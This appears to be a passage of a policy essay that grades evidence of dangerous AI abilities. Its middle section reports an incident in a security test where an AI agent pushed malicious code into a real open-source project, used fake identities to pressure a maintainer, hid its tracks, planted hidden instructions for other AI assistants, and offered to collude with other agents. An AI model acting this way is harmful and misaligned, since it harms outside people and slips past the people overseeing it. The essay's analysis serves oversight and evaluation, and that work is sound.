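Severity has three levels in this example. Limited harm is damage that people can mostly repair, such as fraud. Severe harm meets a threshold in California's law, such as more than 50 deaths. Catastrophic harm means thousands of deaths or more.

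| Grade | Limited harm | Severe harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hint | No action, 6 months | Monitoring, 6 months | Basic filters, 3 months |
| 2. Expert judgement | More tests, 6 months | Basic filters, 6 months | Strong filters, 3 months |
| 3. Controlled comparison | Monitoring, 6 months | Strong filters, 3 months | Delayed release, 2 months |
| 4. Demonstration | Basic filters, 6 months | Limited access, 3 months | Halted training, 1 month |
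| 5. Observed harm | Strong filters, 3 months | Withdrawal, 3 months | Withdrawal and halted training, 1 month |

Filters are "strong" if outside testers have tried hard to get around them. The developer cannot release the model until these filters are ready. Limited access means only vetted users can use the model.

The decision rule explains why the actions get stricter from left to right. In the earlier example, the threshold for a delay was 10%. If a dangerous model could do only 9 units of harm instead of 900, the threshold would be 100/(100 + 9), or 92%. If it could do 9,000 units, the threshold would be about 1.1%. The exact contents of the cells are a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks a halt would let a more reckless developer take the lead would move it further down the table.

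Filters and monitoring stay in place after the expiry date until someone grades the model again, because they usually do little harm. A delay or halt ends on the expiry date unless a new grading supports it. The countdown to that date pauses while the developer owes the graders a test result, so the developer can't wait out a delay or halt by withholding the result.

A stronger successor inherits an alarming grade until good evidence shows that it lacks the ability. It does not inherit a reassuring one.

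### Two findings from earlier

Evidence that models from mid-2025 could substantially help novices make a virus reaches grade 2 because of Deloitte's assessment of Opus 4. Anthropic's planning trial was a controlled comparison, but it loses a grade because a written plan is far from a weapon. Active Site's trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success, so it cannot lower the grade if a doubling is the smallest effect that matters. Under the matrix, the response is strong filters for three months, which is close to what Anthropic did. The grade would have expired before the end of 2025.

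METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is also grade 2. The benchmark index is a trend, which on its own would be only a hint, but outside evaluators reached a similar judgement after 11 weeks with internal data. A controlled comparison is impossible because Anthropic can't be compared with a version of itself that works without AI. If losing track of the research could be catastrophic, the matrix again gives strong filters, but filters on customers' requests would not address a danger from the company's own use of its models. The equivalent would be controls on what models can do inside Anthropic, tested by outsiders. The matrix is therefore better for setting how strict a response should be than for choosing the response.

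### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full abilities.

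One Mythos 5 agent decided to reach its goal through a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and submitted a change containing malicious code. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants, and one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

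The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

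The setup partly encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also went beyond the intended scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The agent had described the people it attacked as "personas", so it might have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the situation with simulated websites. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",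 it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Eight models then went through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including three newer Claude models, did so in 1% or fewer.

The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because these models may behave better or may be better at recognising tests. They considered that they might be in a behavioural test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Astra's rate may overstate how often it would attack targets it thought were real, because it stated in 89% of samples that the responses it was getting were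 fabricated.

This was a demonstration, so the claim that Mythos 5 can mount such an attack without anyone requesting it gets grade 4. The claim that it would do so in ordinary use gets only grade 3, because the model had open internet access, no filters and a nearly impossible task, a combination customers don't get. One success is enough to prove an ability, but showing a tendency also requires estimating how often the behavior occurs, and the real incident allows only a rough estimate. The full attack on the software project happened in one of 43 runs. Even if the runs were independent, which they weren't, a 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.4% to 12%.

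Malicious code in a popular project can spread to everyone who installs it, so severe harm is plausible. Grade 4 then calls for three months of limited access, and Anthropic was already limiting access to Mythos 5. Under the scale, the newer Claude models would inherit the grade for ability, because a test that a model can recognise is unlikely to have an 80% chance of exposing that ability.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

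On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them by using mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in a reasonable time. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers, and they are not an immediate threat to the public.

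The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed this the next day. It had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

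Only a small group of people can examine the evidence. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are restricting access to the research. These restrictions are sensible because attackers could use a published method, but they also make the finding difficult to grade.

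A grader who accepts the NCSC's word would give this grade 4, a demonstration. The NCSC's confirmation works much like the outside statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive details. A stricter grader would want to know whether the centre had checked the mathematics itself or relied on its American partner, and would give grade 3. The finding still seems very likely to be real, because two competing companies found weaknesses separately and a government agency with the relevant expertise risked its reputation by confirming the result.

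The severity of the finding is less certain than the evidence for it. An attack on a rarely used algorithm might do limited harm, while a practical attack on one that protects banks and hospitals could be catastrophic. Depending on the algorithm, a grade 4 finding could justify anything from basic filters to halting training. Only people who know which algorithms are affected can choose the right severity column, so they would have to do this grading in private and publish only the result.

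The matrix also leaves out the most important response, which is for everyone to switch to the newer standards. Halting the models would not repair the algorithms, and someone else could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography. If a danger would remain after the developer halted its model, the matrix should include warning the people who can fix it.

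### Would two graders agree?

Written rules improve agreement between raters but don't guarantee it. In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues asked 25 people to rate medical evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. Agreement between individual raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Graders using the AI scale would probably agree on the kind of evidence but disagree on the adjustments. Suppose they must judge whether the test was too far from the real danger, whether outsiders could check it, and whether a test with a reassuring result was strong enough to count. If two graders have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each judgement, they will agree on all three only about 51% of the time.

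They may also disagree about urgency. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, contrasts the US government's message that AI posed no immediate threat to cryptography with a more urgent warning from the NSA. Both can be right. If replacing an algorithm takes three years and a practical attack is two years away, nobody is in danger today, but everyone should start replacing it now. An eavesdropper can also store encrypted messages and read them once an attack works. The matrix should therefore record when the harm could begin as well as how bad it could be.

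Two graders should work separately and publish both grades with their reasons. If the grades differ by one, the choice can depend on which error would be worse, so the higher grade would apply when the potential harm is catastrophic and the lower one when it is limited. If they differ by more, that is a reason to find out what the graders disagree about before averaging the grades.

### Could a developer game it?

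A developer could avoid a high grade by not looking for evidence. Benchmarks alone can never raise a claim above grade 1, so a developer that never invited experts or ran a trial would never have to do more than add basic filters. To prevent this, each grade should come with a deadline for the next kind of test. If the developer misses the deadline without a good reason, the grade rises by one.

A developer could also keep a model away from a particular tester. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. This does not show that Anthropic was avoiding a bad result, and the institute later included the model in its simulated scenarios. But any scheme that depends on voluntary access lets developers skip a tester. Letting new models inherit their predecessors' alarming grades partly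 solves this, because skipping a test then leaves the old grade in place.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Lowering a result's grade by one level because outsiders cannot check it is reasonable when the result is reassuring. If the same rule applied to alarming results, a developer could get a milder response by keeping its most alarming result secret. Graders should lower the grade of an alarming result for secrecy only if the developer has offered the evidence to a trusted outsider who could not confirm it.

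The wording of the claim matters too. A developer could ask whether its model helps "complete novices" make "a novel pathogen" when the real worry is that it could help a biology graduate make a known one. Someone other than the developer should write the claims before the tests begin.

### Dangers that no test covers

A grade describes evidence that someone already has. A danger nobody has thought of therefore gets no grade, and readers can easily mistake a missing grade for a low one. Suppose a developer reduces the risk from each of five tested dangers to 0.1%, while all the untested ones together carry a 1% risk. Two thirds of the remaining risk then comes from dangers with no grade.

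Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions helps a little, because a developer that has to defend its claim to have considered every threat will probably look for more threats. Developers could also publish the dangers they know they haven't tested, marked "no grade", but neither measure can reveal a danger nobody has imagined.

Some protections work even when no one has identified a specific danger, such as securing the model's weights, limiting what agents can reach on the internet and watching for unusual behaviour. AISI had designed its July challenge to measure hacking skill on a simulated network, not to see whether a model would deceive strangers. It found the attack because its general security monitoring picked up strange traffic.
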